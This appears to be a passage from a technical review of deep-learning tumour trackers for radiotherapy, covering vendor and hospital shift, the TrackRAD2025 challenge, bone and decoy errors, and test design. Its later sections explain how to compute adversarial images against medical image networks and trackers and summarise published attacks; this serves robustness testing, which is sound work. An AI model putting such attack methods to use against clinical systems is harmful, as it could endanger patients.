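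Most hospitals in a study contribute images from one vendor, so a comparison of vendors is also a comparison of hospitals and can be misleading. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) compared collections of heart ultrasound images, and the images from GE machines in one collection, CAMUS, appeared to form a distinct group. However, GE images from different collections did not form a single group. The CAMUS images stood out mainly because of the collection they came from rather than the vendor.

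Scanning the same phantom on different machines rules out patient differences as a cause of variation between scans. Amirian, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization*, scanned one phantom on 13 CT scanners from four manufacturers at eight Swiss institutions. The phantom, which they printed on paper with iodine ink, copied a real patient's anatomy. Although the phantom never changed, the features that neural networks extracted from its scans clustered by manufacturer.

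These clusters had little effect on performance in the task Amirian and colleagues tested. A classifier could still identify four types of liver tissue almost perfectly on scanners missing from its training data. Amirian and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to reveal a larger drop in performance. A visible difference between vendors is therefore a reason to test a tracker, but not evidence that the tracker will fail.

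### Leaving one vendor out

Leave-one-vendor-out testing measures how a model performs on a make of machine it has never met. The tester removes every image from one vendor, trains the model on the rest and tests it on the removed images, then repeats this for each vendor. For vendor v, the gap is

G_v = E(v, trained without v) − E(v, trained with v)

where E is the chosen error measure. Both terms must use the same test patients, none of whom may appear in either training set. The two training sets should also be equally large, since removing a vendor otherwise leaves the network with less to learn from. The developer must not use the removed vendor's images to choose settings either.

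A common alternative is to pool all the images and split them at random. Every vendor then appears in both training and testing, so the result measures performance on new images from familiar machines.

A random split can hide a model's failure on a scanner it has not seen. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) trained models to judge the severity of liver scarring in 460 MRI examinations from three scanners. One model, which used hand-designed measurements of the liver, detected cirrhosis on the third scanner with an AUC of 0.726 when all three scanners contributed training data. When the third scanner contributed none, the AUC fell to 0.171, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

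The cause was a software error that cropped the images in the wrong place, leaving no liver in 115 examinations and setting most of the measurements to zero. On the two training scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients had cirrhosis, so the model could learn that zeros meant cirrhosis. On the third scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had it. The random split hid the problem because training then included some of those 22 patients. After Pritha and colleagues corrected the error, the AUCs were 0.568 and 0.519.

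The choice of test also affected whether one model looked significantly better than the other. Pritha and colleagues measured how often each model correctly ordered two patients with different degrees of scarring. When all scanners were included in training, the hand-designed model scored 0.723 and a deep network scored 0.750, but the difference was not significant. On scanners left out of training, the scores were 0.561 and 0.646, and the deep network was significantly better. Even this test was not completely independent, because one of the three scanners was used in designing both models.

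Leaving one scanner out of training is easier than leaving out a whole vendor. Two of the three scanners in the scarring study were made by Siemens, so a model tested on one of them had already been trained on images from the other. Amirian and colleagues warn that scans from the same manufacturer resemble each other enough to bias such a test. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, a study of tissue images, uses separate tests for new hospitals and new scanners, and trackers should be tested the same way.

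### The liver marker network

*Deep learning‐based CNN method for fiducial marker detection in kilovoltage X‐ray images* comes close to a leave-one-vendor-out test, although the researchers did not design it as one. They used data from 28 patients in LARK, a trial of liver radiotherapy. The 314,625 training images and a further 31,463 validation images came from the same 12 patients. The other 16 patients supplied 4,184 test images, on which people had labelled the gold markers by hand.

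The network classifies 32-pixel-wide squares of the image around a marker's expected position as either marker or background. The software then averages the centres of the squares classified as markers. The researchers aimed for more than 95% of positions to be within 2 mm in each direction of the image. The network met this target over all the test images, with 95.4% horizontally and 97.6% vertically.

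The results for individual hospitals are less reassuring.

| Hospital | Linac | Test patients | Within 2 mm, horizontal | Within 2 mm, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varian | 11 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| 2 | Elekta | 3 | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| 3 | Elekta | 2 | 72.4% | 92.5% |

Neither Elekta hospital met the target in either direction. The 95th-percentile horizontal error was 1.5 mm on Varian machines and 3.1 mm on Elekta machines. Weighting the three hospitals by number of patients gives a horizontal figure of only about 92%, so the network's overall pass depended on the number of images from the Varian hospital.

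The researchers state that training included no Elekta images, but elsewhere they describe the data only as weighted towards Varian. They suggest that the Elekta images' lower contrast and more variable settings also contributed. The study cannot separate these causes, because each hospital's test patients were all treated on one make of linac. The two Elekta hospitals also differed significantly from each other, a difference that vendor alone cannot explain. With only five Elekta patients, differences between individuals may also matter.

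Surgical clips can look like markers, so the researchers included them among the background examples in training. The network still misclassified clips as markers in one patient, whose clips lay near the planned marker position. Because the software averages all the squares it accepts, a clip and a marker close together could produce a position between them.

The network had lower errors overall than template matching, the conventional method, and was within 2 mm horizontally in 98.3% of images, compared with 84.6%. The 98.3% figure is identical to the network's result at the Varian hospital, so this comparison may not cover Elekta machines. The study names clips and stents as a weakness of template matching but gives no separate error figures for images containing either. The network's overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it tracks tumours in patients who have them.

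### The TrackRAD2025 challenge

TrackRAD2025, the competition for tumour tracking on MRI-linacs, collected image sequences from 585 patients at three Dutch hospitals and one each in Germany, Australia and China. The images covered the chest, abdomen and pelvis and came from the 0.35 T MRIdian and the 1.5 T Unity. People outlined the target in every frame of 108 sequences. The organisers released 50 of these for training, along with the 477 unlabelled sequences, and kept 8 for a trial round and 50 for the final test.

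Blöcker, Görts and colleagues (2026), in *MRIgRT real-time target tracking*, report that 148 people from 28 countries registered for the challenge. Fifteen teams made 24 successful final submissions. The organisers ranked 14 of the teams and excluded the other because its algorithm only repeated the first outline. They ranked the teams on each of six measures and averaged the ranks.

Each algorithm received the correct outline on the first frame and had to follow the target through the rest. This is a major difference from most markerless X-ray trackers, which have to find the tumour without an outline. The outlined first frame shows an algorithm what this patient's tumour looks like on this machine on this day, and where the observers chose to draw the boundary.

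| Entry | Main method | Dice | Centre error | Relative dose | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Track'n'Treat | MedSAM2, further trained | 0.891 | 1.7 mm | 0.936 | 43 ms |
| 2. Hkini | SAM 2, further trained | 0.886 | 1.9 mm | 0.963 | 61 ms |
| 3. CoTrackRAD | CoTracker3, no further training | 0.876 | 1.9 mm | 0.925 | 18 ms |
| 4. CIT | SAM 2.1, further trained | 0.871 | 2.2 mm | 0.939 | 24 ms |
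| 5. Reg'n'Track | Three SAM 2.1 models combined | 0.880 | 2.2 mm | 0.932 | 515 ms |
| First outline repeated | None | 0.773 | 3.6 mm | 0.736 | – |
| Human observers | Drawing by hand | 0.891 | 2.7 mm | 0.900 | – |

Relative dose compares the dose that reaches at least 98% of the target with the dose under perfect tracking. Hkini did best on this measure, although Track'n'Treat drew more accurate outlines. Repeating the first outline gave a Dice score of 0.773, so scores near 0.9 are less impressive than they look.

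In an abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), the organisers conclude that the leading methods surpassed the variability between human observers. That claim is too strong. The observers' figures come from the 20 test patients whose tumours five people had outlined, while the algorithms' scores cover all 50. The algorithms also started from the reference outline, whereas the observers had to decide where the tumour ended. The centre error of 2.7 mm is also much larger than the 1.2 mm that the dataset paper gives for human observers. Because the 1.2 mm is a median over patients, a few difficult patients probably account for much of the larger figure.

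The rankings also depended on how the organisers scored missing outlines. They counted a blank frame as a centre error as large as the whole image. Two teams each left just over 100 frames blank and finished tenth and thirteenth. If the organisers had repeated the previous outline in those frames, the teams would have come third and eighth.

### What TrackRAD2025 shows about unfamiliar machines

Blöcker and colleagues found no significant difference in Dice between the two field strengths for four of the five leading entries, while the fifth, CoTrackRAD, did slightly better at 0.35 T. All five did better in the pelvis, where targets move less, than in the chest or abdomen. Only two test patients were clearly difficult for all five. In one, the tumour moved out of the imaging plane, and in the other, it had a blurred edge.

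The result for field strength does not show how a tracker would perform on an unfamiliar vendor's machine, because the training data included both machines. The comparison is also partly between hospitals. The dataset paper lists 25 final test patients at each field strength, and 20 of those at 0.35 T came from hospital D, which had its own team of observers. Easier patients or more consistent outlines at that hospital could have masked a loss of accuracy at 0.35 T.

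Hospital D supplied no training images, so its 20 patients could be used to test models on a new hospital with a familiar machine. Another six test patients had images from an updated Unity sequence that was also absent from the training data. Blöcker and colleagues break the scores down by field strength and body region, not by hospital, and recommend adding unseen hospitals in a future edition. In the meantime, publishing the existing scores separately for hospital D and the updated sequence would help.

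The test also left out a fault specific to the MRIdian, whose image quality falls while the gantry is moving. The organisers chose labelled sequences without this degradation, though the unlabelled images still contain it. A tracker could therefore score well in the competition and fail whenever the gantry moves.

### General-purpose models as trackers

Most of the leading entries used versions of SAM 2, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in photographs and video. A user marks an object in one frame, and the model stores features of that object in memory. For each new frame, it compares the image with the stored features, draws an outline and updates the memory. Because it learned from a wide variety of objects, it does not need to recognise a particular organ.

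The winning entry, Track'n'Treat, used MedSAM2, a version of SAM 2 with additional training on medical images. The team trained it further on 40 labelled sequences and averaged the weights of three saved versions of the network. Hkini trained SAM 2 on 38 labelled sequences, used it to outline 100 unlabelled ones, and then trained it again on both sets. CoTrackRAD, which came third, followed points along the tumour's edge with a model trained only on ordinary and synthetic video, with no medical images.

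Only one team, in seventh place, trained separate networks for each machine and body region. Its Dice score was 0.851, lower than that of any of the six teams above it. *Fine-tuning Segment Anything for Real-Time Tumor Tracking in Cine-MRI* describes the sixth-placed entry, which scored 0.879 using the same procedure for every machine. That team kept the learning rate low so that SAM 2.1 would retain its general abilities. The two teams used different kinds of networks, so comparing their scores does not establish whether specialising by machine helps or harms.

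A group in Eindhoven also reports a more direct comparison in the ESTRO abstract book. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used medical segmentation network, from scratch on 0.35 T sequences from 19 patients, and used 5 more patients for validation. They then tested it against MedSAM-2 on 14 other patients, for whom five observers had drawn outlines. MedSAM-2 was more accurate and took 38 milliseconds per image, compared with 144 for nnU-Net. Further training on the 19 patients hardly improved MedSAM-2.

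The 14 test patients almost certainly came from hospital D, the only one in TrackRAD2025 with five observers. In that case, the comparison also tested performance on data from a hospital missing from training, where a network trained on 19 patients would be at a disadvantage. MedSAM-2 also had the advantage of using earlier frames, while nnU-Net received only the first frame and the current one. The result is good evidence for MedSAM-2 as a complete system, but it does not prove that general training made it better.

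Using these models on kV images would be harder. The models need an outline of the tumour to start from, and nobody can reliably draw one around a prostate on a kV image. The view also changes as the gantry turns, and bones pass in front of the target. Blöcker and colleagues suggest including markerless X-ray tracking in a future challenge, which would show how much of the models' success carries over to X-ray images.

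### From one treatment day to the next

Even on the same machine, a patient's images change between treatment sessions, called fractions. *Inter-fractional portability of deep learning models for lung target tracking* (2024) tested how this affects tracking in six patients treated on a 0.35 T MRIdian. The researchers trained three U-Net variants in two ways. In one, they trained the networks only on images from the first fraction and used them to track the tumour in later fractions. In the other, they updated the networks at each fraction with 20 of that day's images and tested them on the rest.

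The machine's own tracking software had an average Dice score of 0.68. Networks trained only on images from the first day remained useful on later days, improving on this score by 17.0% to 19.3%. Networks updated with a few current images improved on it by 24.7% to 25.7%. If these are relative improvements, the two sets of networks scored about 0.80 and 0.85, respectively.

The benefit of the update may be smaller than it appears. Breathing repeats, so some test images from a session probably looked almost the same as the 20 used for training. A stricter test would train on 20 images from the start of the session and test on images taken several minutes later. The patient also has to wait while someone outlines the 20 images and the network trains on them.

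To measure a day-to-day gap on its own, the tester should train the model on part of the first fraction, then compare its errors on a later part of that fraction with its errors on later days. Without the same-day result, large errors on day two could mean only that the patient is hard to track.

### Patient-specific training and vendor bias

Mylonas and colleagues argue that training a network for each patient can eliminate biases in general models. They also expect their prostate tracker to work in principle on linacs from every manufacturer. The argument is partly right, because a general model can work better on images from the vendor that supplied most of its training set, as the liver marker network probably did. The prostate tracker learns only from DRRs, which do not come from any vendor's linac, so no vendor can dominate its training set. It also learns the outline drawn by the patient's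 own doctor, which avoids a mismatch with another hospital's outlining habits.

But this does not make the tracker equally accurate on every machine. It replaces a shift between vendors with a shift from synthetic to real images, which can differ in size between vendors. A DRR computed without scatter, filtration or sharpening may resemble a Varian image more closely than an Elekta one, or the reverse. The planning CT can also add a vendor effect, since the phantom scans by Amirian and colleagues differed by manufacturer.

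The tests on 30 men included only Varian linacs, so they cannot show whether tracking error differs between vendors. A phantom could be used to test this directly without exposing a patient to extra radiation. The tester scans the phantom once, trains one network on DRRs from that scan, and takes kV images of the phantom at the same known positions and angles on a Varian and an Elekta linac. The network, anatomy and outline are then identical, so a consistent difference in error comes from the imaging equipment or its calibration. Repeating the test on a second linac of each make would show whether the difference comes from the vendor's equipment in general or from one machine.

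Developers can reduce the gap by adjusting the brightness, blur and noise of the DRRs to match a particular imager. The network then depends on that imager again, so a hospital that replaces the imager or updates its processing software would need to repeat the adjustment and the test.

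## High-contrast decoys and optimised adversarial images

A tracker can fail on a clear image from a familiar machine if it mistakes another structure, called a decoy, for the tumour. In ordinary treatment, decoys are part of the patient's own anatomy, but testers also insert artificial ones to find out which ones a tracker mistakes for the tumour. Software can also create an adversarial image, without adding a structure, by slightly changing the pixels in a pattern calculated to make a particular network fail.

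| | Natural decoy | Inserted decoy | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Rib, diaphragm, blood vessel, second nodule | Extra sphere in a phantom or DRR | Change of a few grey levels in every pixel |
| Who or what would produce it in a clinic | The patient's anatomy | Nobody on purpose, but a couch frame or a cable can have the same effect | Someone with access to the images and usually to the network |
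| What a failure shows | The tracker could miss this patient's tumour in normal use | The contrast, size or distance at which the tracker goes wrong | A tiny change can move the estimate a long way, though perhaps never by chance |

Natural decoys also differ in how they move. Ribs stay almost still while a lung tumour moves with breathing. A vessel seen end-on looks like a small round nodule and, like a second nodule, moves with the lung around it. The diaphragm has a strong edge and often moves in time with a nearby tumour, so a tracker that follows the diaphragm instead may do well for a while. However, Li and colleagues cite a warning that this relation does not hold in every patient and that hospitals must check it for each one.

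Studies may include few of the hardest overlaps. Yan and colleagues note that the lung tracker Terunuma's group published in 2023 was tested mainly on large tumours in the right lung. The tests lacked small tumours and tumours in the left lung, where the heartbeat adds movement. An earlier tracker by Yan and colleagues failed when the liver covered much of the tumour.

### Why overlapping bone misleads a tracker

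Bone stands out in kV images because it contains heavier elements than soft tissue, and these absorb low-energy X-rays much more strongly. Terunuma, Tokui and Sakae (2017), in *Novel real-time tumor-contouring method using deep learning to prevent mistracking*, attribute many of the errors of markerless trackers to bone.

Each pixel in an X-ray image adds up the attenuation along its ray, so a tumour behind a rib still contributes to the image. However, the rib produces the strongest edges in that area.

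Template matching shows how this causes an error. The software slides a small picture of the tumour, the template T, across the image I and looks for the position (u, v) with the highest normalised cross-correlation:

NCC(u, v) = Σ I·T / √(Σ I² · Σ T²)

The sums run over all pixels of the template. If the software first subtracts the average brightness, a matched structure that covers n pixels with contrast c adds about nc² to the numerator. If the template includes a piece of rib with a third of the tumour's area and five times its contrast, the rib adds about eight times as much as the tumour (25/3). When the tumour moves and the rib stays still, the best match is where the rib lines up, so the position estimate stays with the rib.

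A neural network does not use this formula, but it can learn to rely on the same strong edges if they help it during training.

### Training a network to ignore bone

Terunuma, Tokui and Sakae tried to remove that help. They divided each patient's planning CT into bone and soft tissue at a brightness of 200 Hounsfield units, the scale on which water is 0. The ribs were above about 250 and the tumour and other soft tissue below about 60. They computed a separate DRR from each part and added the two together with a random shift:

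I_train(x, y) = I_soft(x, y) + I_bone(x + δx, y + δy)

The correct answer for each training image was the tumour's outline in the soft-tissue DRR. The tumour always lay under that outline, but the bones appeared in a different place each time, so a network that relied on them would have made large errors in training. The random shifts also turned one scan into 2,000 training images.

The first test used simple shapes instead of anatomy. The target was a grey ellipse partly covered by a thick black line, and a dark circle with about 1.5 times the ellipse's contrast served as a decoy. The network's errors had an SD of 0.43 pixels, compared with 15.4 pixels for template matching. Lines and circles like these had appeared throughout the training images, so the result shows that a network can learn to ignore a familiar decoy but is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

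The second test used simulated X-ray images of four lung patients. The team doubled the brightness of the bones to make the task harder and kept them in their true position while the soft tissue moved.

| Patient | Network, mean error ± SD | Template matching, mean error ± SD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 ± 1.2 mm | −18 ± 19 mm |
| 2 | 0.56 ± 0.42 mm | −6.1 ± 12 mm |
| 3 | −0.35 ± 0.70 mm | −0.69 ± 13 mm |
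| 4 | −0.01 ± 0.22 mm | −13 ± 14 mm |

This was strong early evidence that the choice of training images can control which structures a network follows. However, the test was easy in other ways. It imitated breathing by stretching the whole soft-tissue image along the body, using the same formula in training and testing. As a result, the tumour, vessels and diaphragm always moved together, and the test included no soft-tissue decoy that moved out of step with the tumour.

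The network's errors for Patient 1 were largest when the patient breathed in, and Terunuma and colleagues think this was because the diaphragm had left the image. They regard the pattern as evidence that the network used the tumour's surroundings as well as the tumour. Using the surroundings can help when the tumour is faint, but a network that has learned to ignore ribs and rely on the diaphragm may be misled by the diaphragm instead.

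The study also shows that a high correlation with the tumour's path is weak evidence of correct tracking, because the software can follow a similar movement in the wrong place. In patient 1, template matching with a template made from soft tissue alone had a correlation of 0.91 with the true path but a mean error of −13 mm.

### Removing bone with two X-ray energies

Another remedy is to take the bone out of the image before tracking with dual-energy imaging, which Kaur and colleagues used in their scatter tests. The software subtracts the logarithms of the high-voltage and low-voltage images:

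ln I_DE = ln I_high − ω ln I_low

Bone loses more of its attenuation than soft tissue does when the energy rises, so a suitable weight ω cancels the bone and leaves some of the soft tissue. As a rough illustration with single photon energies of 60 and 40 keV, equal masses of bone and soft tissue have these attenuation coefficients:

| | 60 keV | 40 keV | 60 keV − 0.473 × 40 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
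| Bone | 0.315 cm²/g | 0.666 cm²/g | 0 |
| Soft tissue | 0.206 cm²/g | 0.268 cm²/g | 0.079 cm²/g |

The bone disappears, but only 38% of the soft-tissue signal is left, and the result contains noise from both images. The low-voltage image is also more vulnerable to scatter from the treatment beam.

Real dual-energy imaging needs special equipment. *Deep learning-based dual-energy subtraction synthesis from single-energy kV x-ray fluoroscopy* (Wang, Ichiji and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs from other groups. One switches the X-ray tube rapidly between voltages, but the tumour can move in the short interval between images. The other uses a two-layer detector to obtain both images from a single exposure. The paper also cites a study in which real dual-energy images made lung tumours easier to detect and improved template matching.

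Their own method needs only an ordinary kV image. They trained a U-Net to predict the bone-free picture, using 36,000 pairs of synthetic images from a digital phantom of the body. On new images from the phantom, the network removed the ribs almost perfectly. They then applied it to real X-ray images of ten lung patients and tracked the tumours by template matching, using hand-drawn outlines as the reference for the true position.

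| | Original images | Bone-suppressed images |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (root mean square) | 1.80 mm | 1.68 mm |
| Average success rate | 50.2% | 54.9% |
| Processing time per image | 5 ms | 55 ms |

The benefit is small, and nearly half of the total reduction in error came from one patient, whose error fell from 3.05 to 2.23 mm. Wang and colleagues call the improvement slight and not significant. The success rate is hard to interpret because an image counted as a success if the error was below a quarter of that tumour's range of movement, a limit that varied from 0.8 to 4.9 mm between patients. In patient 10, the error fell from 2.45 to 2.10 mm, but the success rate also fell, from 86.3% to 84.6%.

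Much of the disappointing result stems from what the network did to the images. It removed only some of the ribs and left the spine, and in five patients it also erased texture and edges of the tumour itself. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between clean synthetic images and real ones with noise and scatter. A tester should therefore check what a suppression network removes and how it alters the tumour, and should measure tracking on the processed images rather than judge them by how little bone is visible.

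### Networks that isolate the target

A more direct approach is to train a network to produce an image of the tumour alone. *Markerless Lung Tumor Motion Tracking by Dynamic Decomposition of X-Ray Image Intensity* (Homma, Takai and colleagues, 2013) proposed a forerunner without deep learning, which separates the moving tumour's contribution to the image from everything else. A single image does not contain enough information to do this when several structures overlap, so the method collects information over successive images. Separation by movement should work best against a rib that stays still, and it cannot distinguish the tumour from a second nodule that moves exactly in step with it.

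*Deep learning-based target decomposition for markerless lung tumor tracking in radiotherapy* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues) trains a conditional GAN for each patient on pairs of synthetic images, one showing the whole chest and the other only the target. During tracking, the network turns each kV image into a picture of the target, and template matching locates the target in that picture.

In nine patients with beacons implanted near the tumour, the average error was 0.8 ± 0.7 mm along the body and 0.9 ± 0.8 mm sideways in the image. Of 4,312 images, 92.2% had an error below 2 mm along the body. These results are much better than those for synthetic bone suppression, but the patients and measures differ, so the studies are not directly comparable. Fu and colleagues' success rate also ignores sideways errors.

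Isolating the target creates a new way to fail, because the network can draw a convincing tumour on top of a decoy, and the template will then match it very well. Fu and colleagues enlarged their training set by shifting the whole 4D-CT, which moves the tumour and its surroundings together. The network could therefore learn only from the breathing phases that the two move relative to each other. A decoy test would show whether those phases were enough.

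### How region selection can send the estimate to a decoy

A tracker's last step can also cause errors that the network alone would not. Many networks mark every pixel that looks like tumour, and a simple rule then turns the marked pixels into a position. The prostate tracker of Mylonas and colleagues kept the largest connected region, while Terunuma and colleagues used the average position of all marked pixels.

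Suppose a tumour 20 mm across covers 314 mm² of the image, and the network also marks a round decoy 15 mm across, with an area of 177 mm², centred 40 mm away. A rule that selects the largest region correctly picks the tumour. But if a rib crosses the middle of the tumour and the network fails to mark a strip 6 mm wide, the marked region splits into two pieces of 98 mm² each. Together they are still larger than the decoy, but the rule compares regions individually, so it selects the decoy.

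| What the network marks | Error with largest region | Error with all marked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tumour | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| Whole tumour and decoy | 0 mm | 14 mm |
| Split tumour | 6 mm | 0 mm |
| Split tumour and decoy | 40 mm | 19 mm |

Neither rule is safe. Averaging all the pixels puts the estimate between the tumour and the decoy as soon as a decoy appears. Choosing the largest region keeps the estimate on the tumour until the tumour's biggest piece becomes smaller than the decoy, and then the estimate jumps all the way to the decoy in a single image.

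A low threshold makes the jump more likely. At the prostate tracker's threshold of 10%, a faint response counts as much as a strong one, so the tracker would choose a 200 mm² decoy at 12% over a 150 mm² tumour at 95%. If it instead added up the output in each region, the decoy would score 24 and the tumour about 143, and it would choose the tumour.

Deleting small regions removes only small decoys. Yan and colleagues do this to their training outlines, which is reasonable because those outlines come from a known tumour. Doing it to a network's output could delete the last visible piece of a tumour partly hidden behind a rib. Choosing the region nearest to the previous estimate would prevent sudden jumps, but if the tracker had already moved to the decoy, this rule would keep it there.

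### A decoy test

A decoy test adds one structure of known properties to images that the tracker normally handles well. The safest way to build it is to place the structure in the CT before computing the DRR. To add a sphere to a recorded kV image, the tester multiplies each raw pixel value by

exp(−2 Δμ √(R² − ρ²))

where R is the sphere's radius, ρ is the distance from its centre to the ray through that pixel, and Δμ is the difference in attenuation between the sphere and the tissue it replaces. The tester also has to blur the sphere as the detector would, or the test will measure the response to an unnaturally sharp edge.

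| Property | Test values |
|---|---|
| Contrast, relative to the tumour | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 |
| Diameter, relative to the tumour | 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 |
| Distance between centres | 10, 20, 40 and 80 mm |
| Movement | Still, in step, a quarter-cycle late and half a cycle late |

Testing all combinations would take 400 tests for each patient and imaging angle. As in the geometric tests, a tester can start with a decoy that matches the tumour's size and contrast, then change one property at a time before trying combinations. Placing the decoy on several sides of the tumour also matters, because anatomy on one side may already confuse the tracker. If the decoy overlaps the tumour, the test also measures how well the tracker handles a hidden edge, so those results should be reported separately.

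A decoy that moves half a cycle behind the tumour rises while the tumour falls. If both move 10 mm either way and their average positions are 20 mm apart along the body, the distance between them varies from 0 to 40 mm, and they meet once per breath. This is a hard test for trackers that use earlier images, because they may follow the wrong structure after the two meet. A network that processes each image separately doesn't use earlier positions, so the movement affects it only by changing where the two structures are.

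A decoy that moves in step with the tumour is the hardest to notice from the output, because the estimated path has the right shape and timing and differs from the true path only by a constant offset.

The main result is the capture rate, the share of images in which the estimate p is nearer to the decoy at d than to the tumour at t:

‖p − d‖ < ‖p − t‖

Every capture implies an error of more than half the distance between the tumour and the decoy, or more than 5 mm for a decoy 10 mm away. When the decoy is close, ordinary jitter can also move an estimate past the halfway point, so the tester should calculate the capture rate for the unaltered images, using the place where the decoy would have been, and subtract it from the rate measured with the decoy.

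A decoy can pull an estimate towards itself without capturing it. If p₀ is the estimate on the unaltered image, the pull is

(p − p₀) · (d − t) / ‖d − t‖²

A pull of 0 means that the decoy did not shift the estimate in the decoy's direction, and 1 means that the estimate moved the full distance to the decoy. If a decoy 20 mm away has a pull of 0.15, it moves the estimate by 3 mm. That shift exceeds a 2 mm tolerance, but the capture rate would still be zero.

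Testers can repeat part of this with a physical phantom by adding nodules of different materials. Two of the three tumours in the MATCH phantom could act as decoys for the third, but all three would move together because the phantom is rigid.

### How to calculate an adversarial image

Adversarial images come from the same calculation that trains a network. During training, software works out how to change the network's internal values so that its error, the loss L, becomes smaller. An attack leaves the network alone and works out how to change the image so that the loss becomes larger. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

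x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the image, f the network and y the correct answer. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so almost every pixel changes by the same small amount ε.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they all increase the loss. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at pixel i, the loss rises by approximately ε Σ|gᵢ|. With random signs, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is ε√(Σgᵢ²). In an image of 256 by 256 pixels with equal gradients, the calculated pattern would be 256 times as effective as random noise of the same strength. Real gradients are uneven, so the ratio is smaller.

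For a tracker, the natural loss is the squared displacement from the true position t:

L(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − t‖²

This has an awkward flaw. If the tracker is exactly right, the gradient is zero and the attack cannot start. The tester can avoid the problem by choosing a direction u in the image, such as towards the feet, and pushing the estimate that way:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ(u · f(x)))

Repeating this for several directions shows where the tracker is weakest. Splitting the change into many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each usually makes the attack stronger.

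Trackers that first draw an outline need one more adjustment, because thresholds and region selection have no useful gradient. The tester can replace them during the attack with a weighted average position:

c = Σ pᵢrᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the network's output at pixel i and rᵢ is the pixel's position. Raising pᵢ moves c at the rate (rᵢ − c)/Σpⱼ, so a faint response far from the tumour has more influence than one beside it. The attack therefore tends to create distant spots. The tester must then run the altered image through the tracker's real selection rule, which may discard those spots or, if one has grown large enough, jump to it.

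### Attacks on medical networks

Attacks on medical outlining software date back to at least 2019. In *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019), the one-step method reduced the Dice score for the core of brain tumours by 30.5%, and a version with repeated steps by 58.3%. *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) describes a targeted attack on eye and skin images that made a network draw a region in a shape the attacker chose. A similar attack on a tracker could produce a plausible tumour outline in the wrong place.

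Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network whose task is closer to tracking. The network detects faint discs 3 to 7 mm wide in CT images of a plastic phantom, estimates how confident a person would be of seeing one, and gives its position. Hospitals could use it to choose a lower CT dose. To attack the position, the researchers sorted the distance between the positions given by the network and by a person into three grades, and increased the part of the loss that depends on the coordinates.

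| Attack | Changed confidence rating | Changed localisation grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, small changes | – | about 25% |
| Gradient sign, moderate changes | up to 75% | about 42% |
| Slower search for the smallest harmful change | 52% | 55% |

The 75% counts any change on the four-level rating, from "not present" to "certainly present", as a successful attack, so some of these changes may have mattered little. The localisation figures do not give a displacement in millimetres, but they show that position is vulnerable as well as classification. Testing with only the one-step attack would have made position look considerably safer.

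The altered images looked normal to people at these strengths. Some measures of fine texture changed, but overall brightness statistics hardly did, so a quality check based on average brightness would be unlikely to detect the altered images.

Balli and colleagues then retrained the network with fresh adversarial images generated at every stage of training. The slower attack now succeeded in 7% of cases, or 13% when the training also covered localisation, and accuracy on normal images did not fall significantly. However, a stronger one-step attack still changed the rating in about 60% of images. Adding a fixed set of adversarial images made in advance had not helped.

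### Attacks on video trackers

Because tracking runs over many frames, an attacker can build on each successful one. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked five trackers that follow objects in ordinary video. They designed the attack's loss function to make a tracker confuse the target with the background and shift or resize the box around it. They limited the change in any pixel to 10 grey levels out of 255, and started the calculation for each frame from the pattern that had worked on the previous one.

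The table gives results on a standard set of 60 videos. The score, where higher is better, combines how well the tracker's box overlaps the target and how often the tracker loses it.

| Tracker | Normal video | Random noise | Attack | Attack, then defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.287 | 0.236 | 0.093 | 0.192 |
| SiamCAR | 0.283 | 0.262 | 0.115 | 0.156 |
| RT-MDNet | 0.153 | 0.139 | 0.084 | 0.111 |
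| DiMP | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.101 | 0.174 |
| TransT | 0.277 | 0.244 | 0.096 | 0.140 |

Random noise of the same strength did far less harm, as expected from the gradient calculation. A noise test is therefore a poor measure of a tracker's resistance to an attack. The defence, which estimates the harmful pattern and subtracts it, recovered only part of the lost performance.

The choice of measure again affects the conclusion. In this test, the software restarts a tracker that has lost its target. The attack hardly changed how well TransT's box overlapped the target while it was tracking (0.600 before and 0.595 after), but TransT's score for lost targets rose from 0.50 to 2.21.

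These trackers search near the target's last known position, so one error makes the next more likely. The SAM 2 models that did well in TrackRAD2025 also carry information from frame to frame and could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. A network that processes each X-ray image independently would not carry an error from one image to the next.

### Do adversarial images matter in a clinic?

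Critics argue that optimised adversarial images are unlikely to appear during treatment. An attacker would usually need a copy of the network and a way to alter images between the detector and the tracker. Someone with that access could probably do more harm by changing the reported tumour position directly. Patient-specific training adds another obstacle because each patient has a different network.

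Random noise is extremely unlikely to produce an optimised adversarial pattern. If noise is equally likely to brighten or darken each pixel, the chance that it would match the required direction in just 1,000 pixels is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. An attack's success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a tracker will fail.

Some attacks need less access than this argument assumes. Jia and colleagues also calculated in advance a single pattern that an attacker can add to every frame, which takes almost no computing time during tracking. They transferred patterns from one tracker to another as well, but transfer is unreliable. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) found that modern attacks carried over poorly to detectors built on transformers, a newer type of network.

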